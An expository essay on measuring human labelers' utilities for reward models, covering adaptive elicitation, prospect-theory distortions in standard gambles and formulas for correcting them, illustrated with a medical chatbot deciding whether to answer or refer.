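
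Regan and Boutilier simulated all the answers by drawing a true reward function at random and having the computer answer from it without error, so the results show how few questions an ideal labeler would need. With people, one wrong answer can permanently exclude the true reward function, and the guarantee on the maximum loss then no longer holds. They left noisy answers to future work. The calculation also needs a list of all states and actions and the chances of moving between states, which nobody has for a chatbot. A chatbot developer can still use the main idea of skipping questions about responses that none of the candidate systems would give.

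The middle of the range is often a poor place to ask. *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, by Wang and Boutilier, instead chooses the question expected to leave the least regret, treating all remaining utilities as equally likely. In the medical example, the maximum regret starts at 0.05. A question at 50% has an even chance of reducing it to zero or leaving it unchanged, while a question at 95% reduces it to zero either way. In their simulated auctions, where a bidder with unknown utilities had to choose among 27 combinations of bids, the actual loss averaged under 10% after five questions, but the software needed about 20 to guarantee a loss that small. A rule that judged each question by its less helpful answer did very badly, stopping after at most five questions because every remaining question had some answer that wouldn't help.

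### Starting from what other people have answered

Minimax regret ignores how likely each reward function is. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) instead starts with a probability distribution over a new person's utilities, estimated from similar people. The software updates the distribution after each answer and recommends the option with the highest expected utility under it. It stops asking questions once the expected loss from that recommendation falls below a threshold.

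Chajewska and colleagues choose questions by their value of information, meaning how much the answer is expected to improve the decision. Suppose earlier labelers' utilities for B were spread evenly between 0.9 and 1. Without asking anything, the developer expects a utility of 0.95 whether the system refers or answers. A question at 95% splits the labelers into two equal groups. The system can then refer for those above 0.95, which gives them 0.975 on average, and answer for those below, which gives them 0.95. The overall average rises to 0.9625, so the question is worth 0.0125. A question at 98% would be worth only 0.008. Chajewska and colleagues prove that, for any one outcome, the most valuable question is always at a point where two strategies have equal expected utility, which here is 0.95. If earlier labelers had ranged evenly from 0.94 to 1, referring would already be right for five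 in six of them, and even the best question would be worth less than 0.001, so the developer could reasonably ask nothing.

They tested the method on the utilities of 51 pregnant women considering prenatal tests, a decision with 108 possible outcomes. They estimated the distribution from four-fifths of the women and tested the software on the rest. It asked an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions with the looser of two stopping thresholds and 5.9 to 9.0 with the stricter one, depending on the mother's age. With the looser threshold, the average loss in utility was between 0.01 and 0.04, but the largest was 0.28, so a few women would have received poor advice. Using real people's utilities makes the test more realistic than Regan and Boutilier's, but the answers were still free of error because the computer derived them from the recorded utilities.

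Most of the questions were far from the woman's indifference point, which would have made them easier to answer. The software moves from one outcome to another instead of narrowing each down to its exact value, as bisection does. The questions won't always be easy, though. If B is worth 0.96, the question that matters is at 0.95, even if the labeler finds it hard to answer.

Later designs have done well with real respondents. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that also updates a distribution after each answer, but chooses questions to learn about a person's attitudes to risk and delay, not to make one decision. In simulations, its estimates were about twice as accurate as those from established methods. In a representative survey of 2,000 Americans with real payments,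 it was faster and its estimates were more stable over time. *Fast and Simple Adaptive Elicitations* describes a method that needs no starting distribution. It keeps upper and lower bounds on a whole curve, here the one relating stated probabilities to the weight people give them, and repeatedly halves the widest gap. In a representative online sample, it predicted people's other choices better than the alternative methods did.

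Adaptive methods choose the order of the questions and usually assume that this order doesn't affect the answers. Lenert's trial suggests that it can. Bouchouicha, Wu and Vieider, in *Choice lists and standard patterns of risk-taking*, also found that people's pattern of risk-taking differed depending on whether they saw the same choices in a list or one at a time. A developer could check for order effects by giving some labelers the same questions in random order.

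Stopping early also makes the answers less useful for later decisions. Knowing that B is worth more than 0.95 doesn't show whether a successor with a 1% error rate should answer, so the developer has to ask the labelers another question at 99%. When the answers will train a reward model for several versions, it makes sense to ask at each error rate those versions might have.

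## How people's answers to gambles depart from expected utility

A standard gamble converts the labeler's indifference probability directly into a utility. This is correct only if she treats a 97% chance as 97% and gives a loss no more weight than an equal gain. Most people do neither, but they depart from expected utility regularly enough that psychologists have written formulas to describe how.

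### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory in 1979, and a revised version in 1992, to describe how people choose rather than to advise them. As *Learning Global Equilibria in Non-Concave Prospect Theoretic Games* (2026) summarises it, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. They tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain, and to accept or even seek it when they stand to lose. A gamble's value is still a weighted sum, but subjective values replace utilities and decision weights replace probabilities.

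With the estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, the subjective values are

v(gain of x) = x^0.88

v(loss of x) = −2.25 × x^0.88.

The exponent is below 1, so each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before, and doubling a gain makes it only 1.84 times as valuable. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain.

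The decision weight of a chance p is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. *Probability Weighting and Utility Curvature in QALY-Based Decision Making* (Bleichrodt, van Rijn and Johannesson, 1999) reports that Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ at 0.61, a 1% chance gets a weight of 0.055, a 50% chance gets 0.42 and a 99% chance gets 0.91. People therefore overweight chances below about 35% and underweight those above it.

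If a gamble offers a gain or a loss, the gain's chance goes through the gain curve and the loss's chance through the loss curve. If both outcomes are gains, the better one gets w(p) and the worse one gets the remainder, 1 − w(p). Together these formulas predict what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern:

| Gamble | Average result | Sure amount predicted to be equally good |
|---|---|---|
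| 90% chance of winning $25 | +$22.50 | +$17.00 |
| 10% chance of winning $25 | +$2.50 | +$3.70 |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$18.70 |
| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$3.30 |

People should be cautious about likely gains and unlikely losses. They should take risks for an unlikely gain, or to escape a likely loss.

The original findings have held up well. *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (IPS News, 2020) describes a replication in which more than 4,000 participants in 19 countries answered nearly every question from the 1979 paper as people had in the 1970s. In *When Are Decisions Improvable* (2026), Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues found another well-known departure from expected utility. Participants chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The gamble's average payoff was $1 more than the sure amount in half the pairs and $1 less in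 the other half. Someone who cared only about average payoffs would take the sure amount half the time, but participants took it 74% of the time. When the researchers multiplied the chances in both options by 0.2, participants chose the safer option less often, by 15 percentage points. Expected utility rules this out, because multiplying both chances by the same number can't change which option has the higher expected utility.

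Risk-seeking for small chances is less dependable. In an experiment by George Wu, described on the research methods blog Data Colada, participants made simple choices between two options, and only half chose a 10% chance of a prize over getting the gamble's average value for sure. The size of the weighting effect is also uncertain. Bleichrodt and colleagues list two other estimates of γ for gains, 0.56 and 0.71. These give a 97% chance a weight of 0.80 and 0.90 respectively, compared with 0.84 using Tversky and Kahneman's estimate.

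### What the distortions do to a standard gamble

In the medical example, the labeler compares advice to see a doctor (B) with a gamble between a correct answer (A) and a dangerous error (C). If she weights probabilities, she is indifferent when w(p) equals B's utility. Suppose that utility is 0.84, so that she is indifferent at a 97% chance of A and the developer records B's utility as 0.97. The present system gives A 95% of the time. Because this is below the recorded 97%, the developer will conclude that the system should refer the patient, even though answering is better by her true utility.

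Bleichrodt points out that people overweight the chance of the better outcome when the indifference probability is below about 35%, which pushes the measured utilities down. People's answers to standard gambles are usually well above that, so weighting mostly pushes utilities up.

Loss aversion pushes them up at every level if the labeler takes B as her reference point. Write u for B's utility, so that A is a gain of 1 − u and C is a loss of u. If she gives losses 2.25 times the weight of gains but treats probabilities correctly, she is indifferent when

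p × (1 − u) = 2.25 × (1 − p) × u.

For u = 0.9, this gives p = 0.953, which is again enough to change the decision about the medical system, even though B is worth less than 0.95 to her.

The next table gives the utility a developer would record for a labeler with Tversky and Kahneman's probability weighting, their loss aversion, or both. Gains and losses are differences in utility, with no further curvature.

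| B's utility | Recorded with weighting | Recorded with loss aversion | Recorded with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| 0.7 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Probability weighting and loss aversion don't simply add up. If C has a 1% chance and the labeler sees both outcomes as gains, C gets the weight that A doesn't, which is 0.09. If she sees C as a loss, the weighting curve for losses gives it only 0.04, but loss aversion multiplies this by 2.25, which makes it 0.09 again. For a response near the top of the scale, weighting alone therefore distorts the recorded utility about as much as both effects together. The distortions also shrink the differences between responses, which loses information. In the table, responses worth 0.7 and 0.9 have recorded utilities only 0.06 apart.

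Bleichrodt considers a third distortion, scale compatibility, in which people give extra weight to whatever their answer is measured in, such as years or probabilities. A standard gamble contains three probabilities: the certainty of B, the chance of A and the chance of C. If the labeler dwells on the certainty of B or the chance of C, the gamble looks worse and she asks for a higher p. If she dwells on the chance of A, she accepts a lower p. The theory doesn't predict which probability she will dwell on, so Bleichrodt calls this effect ambiguous. He still concludes that all the distortions together push standard-gamble utilities up.

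Van Osch and Stiggelbout (2008), in *The construction of standard gamble utilities*, had 45 healthy people think aloud while they gave utilities for six states of rheumatoid arthritis. They most often used the sure outcome as their reference point, which supports Bleichrodt's account of loss aversion. They also paid relatively more attention to the worst outcome, and more attention to it was associated with higher utilities. This suggests that scale compatibility also raises utilities, at least for this kind of question.

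A labeler who reads about a stranger's conversation may choose a different reference point. If she compares the outcomes with the patient's current dizziness, B is a gain and only C is a loss. If she thinks the patient is entitled to a correct answer, both B and C are losses. The wording can encourage any of these readings, so a developer who wants to know how loss aversion affects the answers could also ask a few labelers to think aloud.

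### Gaps between methods

Different question forms should give the same utilities, so a gap between their results is evidence of distortion. Health economists have most often compared the standard gamble with the time trade-off, which involves no risk. If someone finds ten years with back pain as good as eight years in full health, the time trade-off gives life with back pain a utility of 8/10, or 0.8. Studies usually find that the standard gamble gives higher utilities than the time trade-off for the same condition.

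The traditional explanation is that the time trade-off understates the utility of life with back pain. Dividing eight by ten assumes that every year is worth the same, but if later years matter less, eight healthy years are worth more than 80% of ten healthy years. For example, if the value of a lifespan grows with its square root, the utility is √0.8, or about 0.89.

Bleichrodt argues that this explanation is incomplete. The standard gamble makes no assumption about the value of extra years, because both options last equally long. If people followed expected utility, their standard gamble answers should match their other choices at least as well as their time trade-off answers do. Several studies found that the time trade-off answers matched better.

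His explanation is that the errors in the time trade-off partly cancel. Someone who starts from ten years with back pain sees the years she would give up as a loss, so loss aversion makes her give up fewer of them, which raises the utility. Because she answers in years, scale compatibility makes years count for more, which also raises the utility. The declining value of later years lowers it, and probability weighting has no effect because nothing is uncertain. In the standard gamble, little offsets the errors that raise the utility.

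Because errors can offset each other, fixing only one can make a measurement worse. An earlier study by Bleichrodt and Magnus Johannesson found that time trade-off utilities agreed best with people's preferences when the calculation treated all years as equally valuable. If so, adjusting only for the declining value of later years would remove the error that offsets the others. Bleichrodt considers this conclusion tentative and warns that an individual's errors may differ from the average.

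The time trade-off can also show loss aversion. If the interviewer instead asks how many years with back pain would be as good as eight healthy years, the person gives up health to gain time. Loss aversion now lowers the measured utility of back pain, while scale compatibility still raises it. A developer who has labelers express harms in days of illness could also ask in both directions, and a large difference between the answers would point to loss aversion.

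The standard gamble also gives different results from questions that ask people to compare two gambles, the form that *Lottery Equivalents* proposed. Dolan, Jones-Lee and Loomes, in *Risk-risk versus standard gamble procedures for measuring health state utilities*, compared the two and found substantially higher utilities with the standard gamble. The possible explanations they consider are alternatives to expected utility, a bias towards the status quo, and the greater difficulty of comparing two gambles.

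Probability weighting alone would produce a gap like this. Suppose B's utility is 0.9 and the labeler weights probabilities by Tversky and Kahneman's curve for gains. A standard gamble then puts B's utility at 0.99. If she instead chooses between a 50% chance of B and some chance of A, with C as the alternative in both gambles, she is indifferent when the chance of A is about 41.7%. Dividing that by 50% gives B a utility of 0.83. This is too low because the curve is shallow in the middle, so a probability there has to fall by much more than a tenth to reduce its weight by a tenth. The second error is nearly as large as the first, even though neither gamble in the second comparison offers a certain outcome.

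### Whether the departures are preferences or mistakes

The labeler who values B at 0.84 and is indifferent at 97% would choose B if the developer offered her the present system's odds directly, because she gives a 95% chance of A a weight of only 0.79. The system could follow her choice and refer the patient, or follow her utilities and answer. Which is better depends partly on whether the weighting reflects something she cares about or an error she would want to correct.

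In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) argued that much of the departure from expected utility is error. His participants put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes, such as 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what was in it. In the version he calls a mirror, it opened every box and paid the total divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. This mirror has no risk, so valuing it at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake.

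Participants misvalued mirrors in much the same way as lotteries. By Oprea's measure, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one version tended to deviate more in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. A theory based purely on attitudes to risk predicts the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% of participants fit that prediction. Simpler arithmetic made little difference. The effects were weaker in mirrors for a separate group of students with five times the stakes, where the fourfold pattern was 82% as strong as in lotteries and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Oprea concluded that people use shortcuts because they find such options hard to evaluate, and that these shortcuts produce much of what researchers had taken for attitudes to risk.

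Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed his data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*. They found that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the other 25%, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and valued lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On Data Colada, Simonsohn reports that 21% of all participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same amount, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

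Confused answers can resemble the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose someone values gambles by picking an amount at random between $0 and $25. The average pick is $12.50, which is far too high for a 10% chance of $25 and far too low for a 90% chance. In a standard gamble, careless labelers' random picks between 0% and 100% would average 50%, which would lower the recorded utility of a good response, while probability weighting and loss aversion would raise it. The two errors could cancel in the average, leaving the developer with a plausible figure that didn't describe any of the labelers.

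In his *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu* (2025), Oprea objects to the use of medians. Even among participants who made no comprehension errors, the mean value of the mirrors deviated in the direction prospect theory predicts. About three-quarters of all deviations went that way, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained strong. He also says the comprehension questions were meant to teach people the rules rather than test them. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and by the last mirror question the error rate had fallen by more than half. He adds that he never claimed people treat lotteries and mirrors identically, only that similar shortcuts affect both.

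Simonsohn (2025), in *"Complexity" 2*, replies that most of the mirror medians stayed exactly the same when he resampled the data 150 times. In the mirror worth $2.50, only 3% of participants without comprehension errors gave a value near the mean, so the mean was far from almost all of their answers. Both sides agree that most participants who clearly understood the mirrors valued them correctly, and that the rest mostly erred in the direction that prospect theory predicts. They still dispute whether that minority's errors are evidence of how everyone else values real gambles.

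New data from Bernheim and colleagues count against Oprea. In one of their experiments, 1,200 people chose between bags of tickets, much as in Oprea's design. The risky version paid the value of one drawn ticket, and the riskless version paid the average of all the tickets. Participants who answered every comprehension question correctly took the safe option 81% of the time when the alternative was a gamble. When the alternative was riskless but looked like a gamble, they took the "safe" option 49% of the time, almost exactly the share that a correct calculation would give. In another experiment, with a different design, people had to write down what each ticket would pay before choosing. Those who mistook a riskless task for a risky one showed the usual caution, and those who didn't showed very little.

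The same data bear on Oprea's defence of his comprehension questions. Participants who made errors on such questions were more likely to misunderstand later, even though they had received corrections. If the errors had merely identified lazy people who take shortcuts everywhere, those people should have been the most cautious about real gambles, but they were slightly less cautious than the others. However, Bernheim and colleagues studied caution and the effect of scaling down both chances, not loss aversion or the full fourfold pattern. Their checks on understanding also missed many objectively wrong choices in the riskless tasks. Their results show that a pattern in mirrors is poor evidence of mistakes in gambles, but people may still make mistakes in gambles that nobody has a good way to detect.

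Asking labelers how confident they are probably won't reveal those mistakes. When participants were less than fully confident in a choice between gambles, Bernheim and colleagues asked them why. In half the cases, a top-rated reason was that their chosen option was risky. Only 22% of the cases had a top-rated reason that implied they might have chosen badly, such as not understanding the options. A labeler who understands the question may still report low confidence because the patient could be unlucky.

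Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, rejects Oprea's framing. Kahneman and Tversky never presented their findings as rational. They wrote in 1979 that such departures must have "normatively unacceptable consequences", and they based prospect theory on general features of perception, such as people noticing changes in brightness or temperature more than absolute levels. Wakker therefore argues that finding the same patterns without risk supports the theory, and that complexity helps explain the patterns but doesn't replace the theory. Wakker accepts that Oprea's experiment had problems, but expects better experiments to find the patterns in riskless mirrors too.

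### What a developer should make of a labeler's answer

On any of these views, 0.97 is the wrong utility for the labeler who values B at 0.84, but they differ on what the developer should do about her caution.

If Oprea is right, the labeler's extra caution comes largely from the difficulty of the question, and copying it would benefit nobody. Her caution may also change with the question's format. Oprea found that switching from price lists to a different way of stating values changed people's answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. A weighting curve estimated from one kind of question might therefore fail for another, so a developer would do better to simplify the question than to rely on a published γ.

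If Banki and Bernheim and their colleagues are right, an attentive labeler who understands the question will still be cautious, so clearer instructions won't fix the problem. Her caution can still be irrational. Wakker would treat probability weighting as a bias to remove, and Bleichrodt agrees that it has no place in decisions about what ought to happen, because expected utility remains the leading standard for such decisions. On this view, the next step is to correct the answers by formula.

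The psychologist Elke Weber, whom Bleichrodt and colleagues cite, took an intermediate position. She argued that people weight probabilities partly because they misperceive them and partly because underestimating a danger can do more harm than overestimating it. Weber and Britt Kirsner found both influences in choices about money. A labeler who thinks about dangerous medical errors has an obvious reason to avoid underestimating the danger, and she might defend her caution even after someone explained the arithmetic to her.

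A developer can find out where a labeler's caution comes from by asking the question about 100 patients, which involves no chance. If the labeler who values B at 0.84 prefers 95 correct answers and five dangerous errors to 100 referrals, her caution came from how she responds to a gamble about one patient. The developer can then show her the conflict and let her decide which answer to keep. The question should say that the numbers are certain, since many of Oprea's participants seem to have read a sure thing as a gamble.

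## Correcting the answers for known distortions

Showing each labeler where her answers conflict requires an interview. A developer with thousands of answers and no interviewer can instead use a formula to infer the utility behind each answer. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) derived such a formula for the standard gamble in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*.

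Decision analysts had been using expected utility both to work out a person's utilities from her answers and to find the best decision given those utilities. Bleichrodt and his co-authors still used it to find the best decision, but they used prospect theory to work out the utilities, because expected utility can be the right standard for a decision and still be a poor description of how people answer questions.

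The standard gamble and the certainty-equivalent question gave different utilities. The sure outcome stays fixed in a standard gamble, which makes it a natural reference point. It keeps changing in a certainty-equivalent question, so loss aversion should matter less there. Correcting both sets of answers with published estimates of the distortions eliminated the discrepancy.

*Debiasing or regularisation* (Sugden, 2022) reports that the method's proponents considered it "quick and dirty". They would rather have an interviewer ask people to reconsider their inconsistent choices, and recommended the formula for when that isn't practical.

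### The formula

Suppose the labeler in the medical example takes advice to see a doctor (B) as her reference point. A correct answer (A) is then a gain of u(A) − u(B), and a dangerous error (C) is a loss of u(B) − u(C). Let w⁺ and w⁻ be the decision weights for gains and losses, and let λ be the factor by which losses count for more. She values the gamble at

u(B) + w⁺(p) × (u(A) − u(B)) − λ × w⁻(1 − p) × (u(B) − u(C)).

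At her indifference probability this equals u(B), so the weighted gain and the weighted loss must cancel. With A at 1 and C at 0,

w⁺(p) × (1 − u(B)) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(B),

and therefore

u(B) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)).

If she weights probabilities correctly and λ is 1, the formula gives u(B) = p, as expected utility does.

Suppose she is indifferent at 97%. With the estimates from Tversky and Kahneman (1992), the 97% chance of a gain has a weight of 0.840 and the 3% chance of a loss a weight of 0.081. B's utility is then 0.840 / (0.840 + 2.25 × 0.081), or 0.82.

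The labeler may have a different reference point. Van Osch, Wakker and colleagues (2004), in *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities*, give formulas for two other cases. B's utility is w⁺(p) if she sees every outcome as a gain, and 1 − w⁻(1 − p) if she sees every outcome as a loss. Neither formula includes loss aversion, because it only affects choices that involve both gains and losses.

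| Assumption about the labeler who states 97% | B's utility | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| She follows expected utility | 0.97 | The one that refers |
| She is loss-averse but weights probabilities correctly | 0.93 | The one that answers |
| She weights probabilities and sees only losses | 0.92 | The one that answers |
| She weights probabilities and sees only gains | 0.84 | The one that answers |
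| She weights probabilities, is loss-averse and starts from B | 0.82 | The one that answers |

Answering is worth 0.95, so every correction reverses the choice of system. The labeler's answer is the same in every row, so the choice depends on whether the developer corrects it. If the labeler had said 98%, the choice would have depended on which correction the developer used. Correcting only for loss aversion puts B at 0.956, so the system should refer, while the full formula puts B at 0.86, so it should answer.

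The full formula is also very steep near the top. It turns a stated 99% into 0.91 and leaves a stated 100% at 1, so a labeler who answers in whole percentages can't express any utility in between. The threshold for referring falls in that gap, since she would have to hold out for a 99.6% chance of a correct answer for the system to refer.

### Tests of the correction

Nobody can look up a person's true utilities, so researchers test a correction by checking whether it makes her answers agree with one another.

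Oliver (2003), in *The Internal Consistency of the Standard Gamble*, asked 30 people, mostly undergraduates, to choose between a guaranteed number of years in full health and a treatment that could give them more years or fewer. The best outcome was 40 years and the worst was immediate death. The median respondent wanted a 75% chance of 40 years before risking a guaranteed 10 years, and a 90% chance before risking a guaranteed 20.

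Under expected utility, someone who gave both of these answers should value 20 years for sure the same as a 60% chance of 40 years and a 40% chance of 10 years, since 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. When the bad outcome was 10 years instead of death, Oliver's respondents tended to ask for a higher chance than their earlier answers implied. Loss aversion predicts this. With λ at 2.25, the two answers imply utilities of 0.57 for 10 years and 0.80 for 20 years, and a loss-averse person with those utilities would ask for a 72% chance instead of 60%.

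Oliver made seven comparisons of this kind and repeated them with five corrections, all using Tversky and Kahneman's estimates.

| Correction | Comparisons with a significant inconsistency, out of seven |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Probability weighting only, all outcomes as gains | 5 |
| Probability weighting only, starting from the sure outcome | 5 |
| Loss aversion and probability weighting | 3 |
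| Loss aversion, with weighting only for chances up to 10% or from 90% | 6 |
| Loss aversion only | 1 |

Correcting for loss aversion alone was the only change that helped. Oliver suggests that weighting curves estimated from choices about money may not suit choices about years of life, or that probability weighting may not bias the standard gamble at all. But with only 30 respondents, the study may have missed some small inconsistencies. Consistent answers can also be wrong, so the test can rule out a correction but can't show that correcting for loss aversion gives the true utilities.

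Van Osch and colleagues had 45 healthy people value six states of rheumatoid arthritis using both the standard gamble and the riskless time trade-off, and analysed the answers of 43. The uncorrected standard gamble gave the highest utilities. Correcting these as if every outcome were a loss hardly changed them, while correcting them as if every outcome were a gain brought them close to the time trade-off utilities, with no significant difference (p = 0.74). The full correction, with the arthritis state as the reference point, brought them below the time trade-off utilities (p = 0.05).

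The full correction may be closer to the truth than the one that treats every outcome as a gain. Treating every outcome as a gain makes the two methods agree, but van Osch and colleagues argue that the time trade-off is itself too high, so a correction that matches it would be too high as well. Bleichrodt had suggested that the time trade-off's errors partly cancel because people value later years less. Correcting for that decline made no significant difference in this study, so there was little to offset the errors that raise the time trade-off.

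This argument is reasonable but indirect. It relies on people taking the arthritis state as their starting point, which the instructions encouraged by asking them to imagine being in it. A developer has less reason to assume that a labeler starts from B, because nothing in the medical question suggests that the patient already has it.

Both studies applied the same published estimates to everyone, whereas *QALYs without bias* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019) measured the distortions in each person. In sessions of about 55 minutes, 99 students chose between medicines that could lengthen or shorten their lives. These choices were used to measure how each student valued extra and lost years, how loss averse they were, and how they weighted five probabilities. The students also valued three health states with the standard gamble and the time trade-off.

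For the mildest state, which involved slight problems with walking and everyday activities, correction lowered the average utility from 0.75 to 0.51 by the standard gamble and from 0.67 to 0.49 by the time trade-off. The gap between the methods was no longer significant for any of the three states. But when the researchers fitted standard curves to each student's choices, instead of using the measured weights directly, a gap of about 0.1 remained for all three.

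The agreement is encouraging, but the corrected values are hard to believe. A utility of 0.51 means that someone following expected utility would accept almost a 49% risk of immediate death to be rid of slight problems with walking and everyday activities. Dutch researchers derived a value of 0.876 for the same health state from a national sample. Lipman and colleagues attribute much of the difference before correction to their young, healthy participants and to differences in method, and acknowledge that the correction widened it. The two methods may agree because the correction removed their errors or because it pushed both values too low.

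### Whether the estimates fit the labeler

The 1992 estimates describe a typical person, but people differ a lot. In Lipman's study the median λ was 2, but the middle half of the students ranged from 1.00 to 3.52. If we correct only for loss aversion, a stated 97% means a utility of 0.97 at the lower end of that range and 0.90 at the upper end. More than a quarter of the students weren't loss-averse, so correcting their answers for it would introduce an error. For gains, 42% had a weighting curve that bent the opposite way from usual.

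Correcting every labeler's answers with average estimates doesn't give the average of the individual corrections, because the formula is nonlinear. This matters even to a developer who trains one reward model on many labelers and only needs the correction to be right on average. Van Osch and colleagues recommend using individual estimates where they exist, and the published ones only because individual estimates are hard to get. For a labeler who will answer questions for weeks, an hour spent measuring her distortions may be worthwhile.

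Tversky and Kahneman's estimates also come from 25 people's choices about money. Loss aversion seems to carry over to health fairly well, since Lipman's median of 2 is close to their 2.25. Probability weighting carries over less well. Lipman and colleagues fitted Tversky and Kahneman's formula to their data and found much weaker weighting, with a median γ of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses, compared with 0.61 and 0.69 in the original study. With Lipman's medians, a stated 97% becomes 0.90 instead of 0.82. If the medical system gave a dangerous error 15% of the time, answering would be worth 0.85, which is between these two values, so the two sets of estimates would favour different systems.

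The size of the stakes could matter too, because a reward model has to score both poor limericks and dangerous medical advice. Several papers have claimed that loss aversion disappears when stakes are small. *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size* (Bleichrodt and L'Haridon, 2023) responds that those papers may have confused loss aversion with probability weighting and with people's declining sensitivity to larger amounts.

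Prospect theory itself may be the wrong model. Harrison and Swarthout conclude in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* that it falls well short of explaining their experimental data. They favour a theory with probability weighting but no loss aversion, which would put B at 0.84. Oliver's results instead suggest loss aversion without probability weighting, which would put B at 0.93. Both corrections favour answering when the system errs 5% of the time, but they disagree when it errs 10% of the time.

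The studies by Oliver, van Osch and Lipman also asked people about their own lives. A labeler usually judges outcomes for a stranger, so even estimates from health decisions may not apply to her answers.

### Correcting a real preference

Even an accurate estimate of the labeler's distortions wouldn't show that she wants them removed. In *Merely Means Paternalist*, Thoma (2023) accepts for the sake of argument that prospect theory describes people correctly and that expected utility is the right standard for their choices, but still rejects the correction.

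Thoma's main objection is that the correction makes people neutral towards risk in pursuing what they value, although expected utility doesn't require this. A relatively risk-averse labeler can put B 82% of the way from C to A in strength of preference and still be indifferent between B and a gamble with a 97% chance of A and a 3% chance of C, without violating any axiom. There may be several ways to make a labeler's inconsistent choices consistent, and some would keep much of her caution. The formula always removes the entire effect attributed to probability weighting and loss aversion. Thoma would make smaller changes and defer to the person wherever rationality allows more than one answer.

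Thoma also doubts that the corrected utilities measure only how much people value the outcomes. If they don't, a developer who wants the system to ignore the labeler's attitude to risk can't rely on the correction formula to remove it.

Sugden questions the idea that people have a true preference for the formula to recover. Someone who wins a competition might have to choose between €100 for sure and an even chance of €250 or nothing. They may be less willing to gamble if they think of the €100 as already theirs, and so as something they could lose, than if they think of both options as possible winnings. Neither way of looking at the prize is a mistake. Expected utility theory requires a person's choices to be consistent, but it doesn't determine which of two conflicting choices reflects their true preference.

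Sugden nevertheless finds a defensible purpose for the formula, which he calls regularisation. A public health service needs consistent values to divide its budget sensibly between patients. It can construct such values so that they stay broadly in line with people's choices and meet the standard it has set for its own decisions. The service is then responsible for that standard and doesn't have to claim that the people it surveyed were wrong. Sugden thinks this is the best reading of the 2001 paper, which attributed inconsistent answers to flaws in the questions rather than to irrational respondents.

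A chatbot developer is in much the same position. The reward has to be consistent, and the correction doesn't overrule the labeler in her own affairs, because she is answering on behalf of patients. However, the patients bear the risk and may want the caution that the formula removes. The developer should therefore present the removal as its own policy choice, not as a discovery about what labelers really prefer.

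### Correcting answers or changing the question

A developer can also look for a question that people answer with less distortion. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared the two approaches. In the study, 65 economics students in Murcia, Spain, valued two states of health, each lasting 13, 24 or 38 years. They answered five forms of question in separate sessions at least a week apart. Three forms compared a sure outcome with a gamble, and two compared one gamble with another.

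There were ten comparisons between the five forms for each combination of state and duration, 60 in all. When the analysis assumed expected utility and valued every year equally, 44 of the differences were significant. Correcting the answers with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates reduced this to 33, and using estimates fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15. This comparison unfairly favors the fitted estimates, because the researchers chose them to make the five forms agree. Still, it suggests that estimates from other studies remove only some of the distortion.

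The two forms that compared gambles agreed without any correction. One was a lottery equivalent, which compared a 35% chance of the impaired state with a smaller chance of full health. The other gave both options a 35% chance and varied the number of years in full health, so probability weighting cancelled out. For the milder state, the lottery equivalent's median answers implied a utility of 0.46 to 0.49, compared with 0.58 to 0.72 for the standard gamble. Correcting the lottery equivalents with the 1992 estimates made their utilities too high relative to the other forms, probably because the students overweighted chances of 10–20% less than those estimates assume.

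As a possible alternative to correcting the answers, Bleichrodt and colleagues therefore suggest comparing gambles with gambles and applying expected utility. One weakness in their evidence is that the two forms no longer agreed when the researchers kept expected utility but assumed that each extra year is worth less than the one before, as it is for many people.

Researchers could at least check the correction for the medical chatbot with a lottery equivalent. Suppose the labeler who stated 97% now compares a 35% chance of B with some chance of A, with C as the alternative in both gambles. She should be indifferent when the chance of A is about 34% if B is really worth 0.97 to her, or about 29% if B is worth 0.82. Many labelers could probably tell these two chances apart. The question is less useful for a close decision, because the chances of A that correspond to utilities of 0.95 and 0.97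 differ by less than one percentage point.

*Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv, 2007) notes that the trade-off method is robust to probability weighting. However, the method doesn't suit most written answers.

Correction has practical advantages. It works on answers the developer already has, and it lets the developer use the standard gamble, which is easier to read than a choice between two gambles. If the developer keeps the original answers, it can recalculate every utility when better estimates of the distortions become available.

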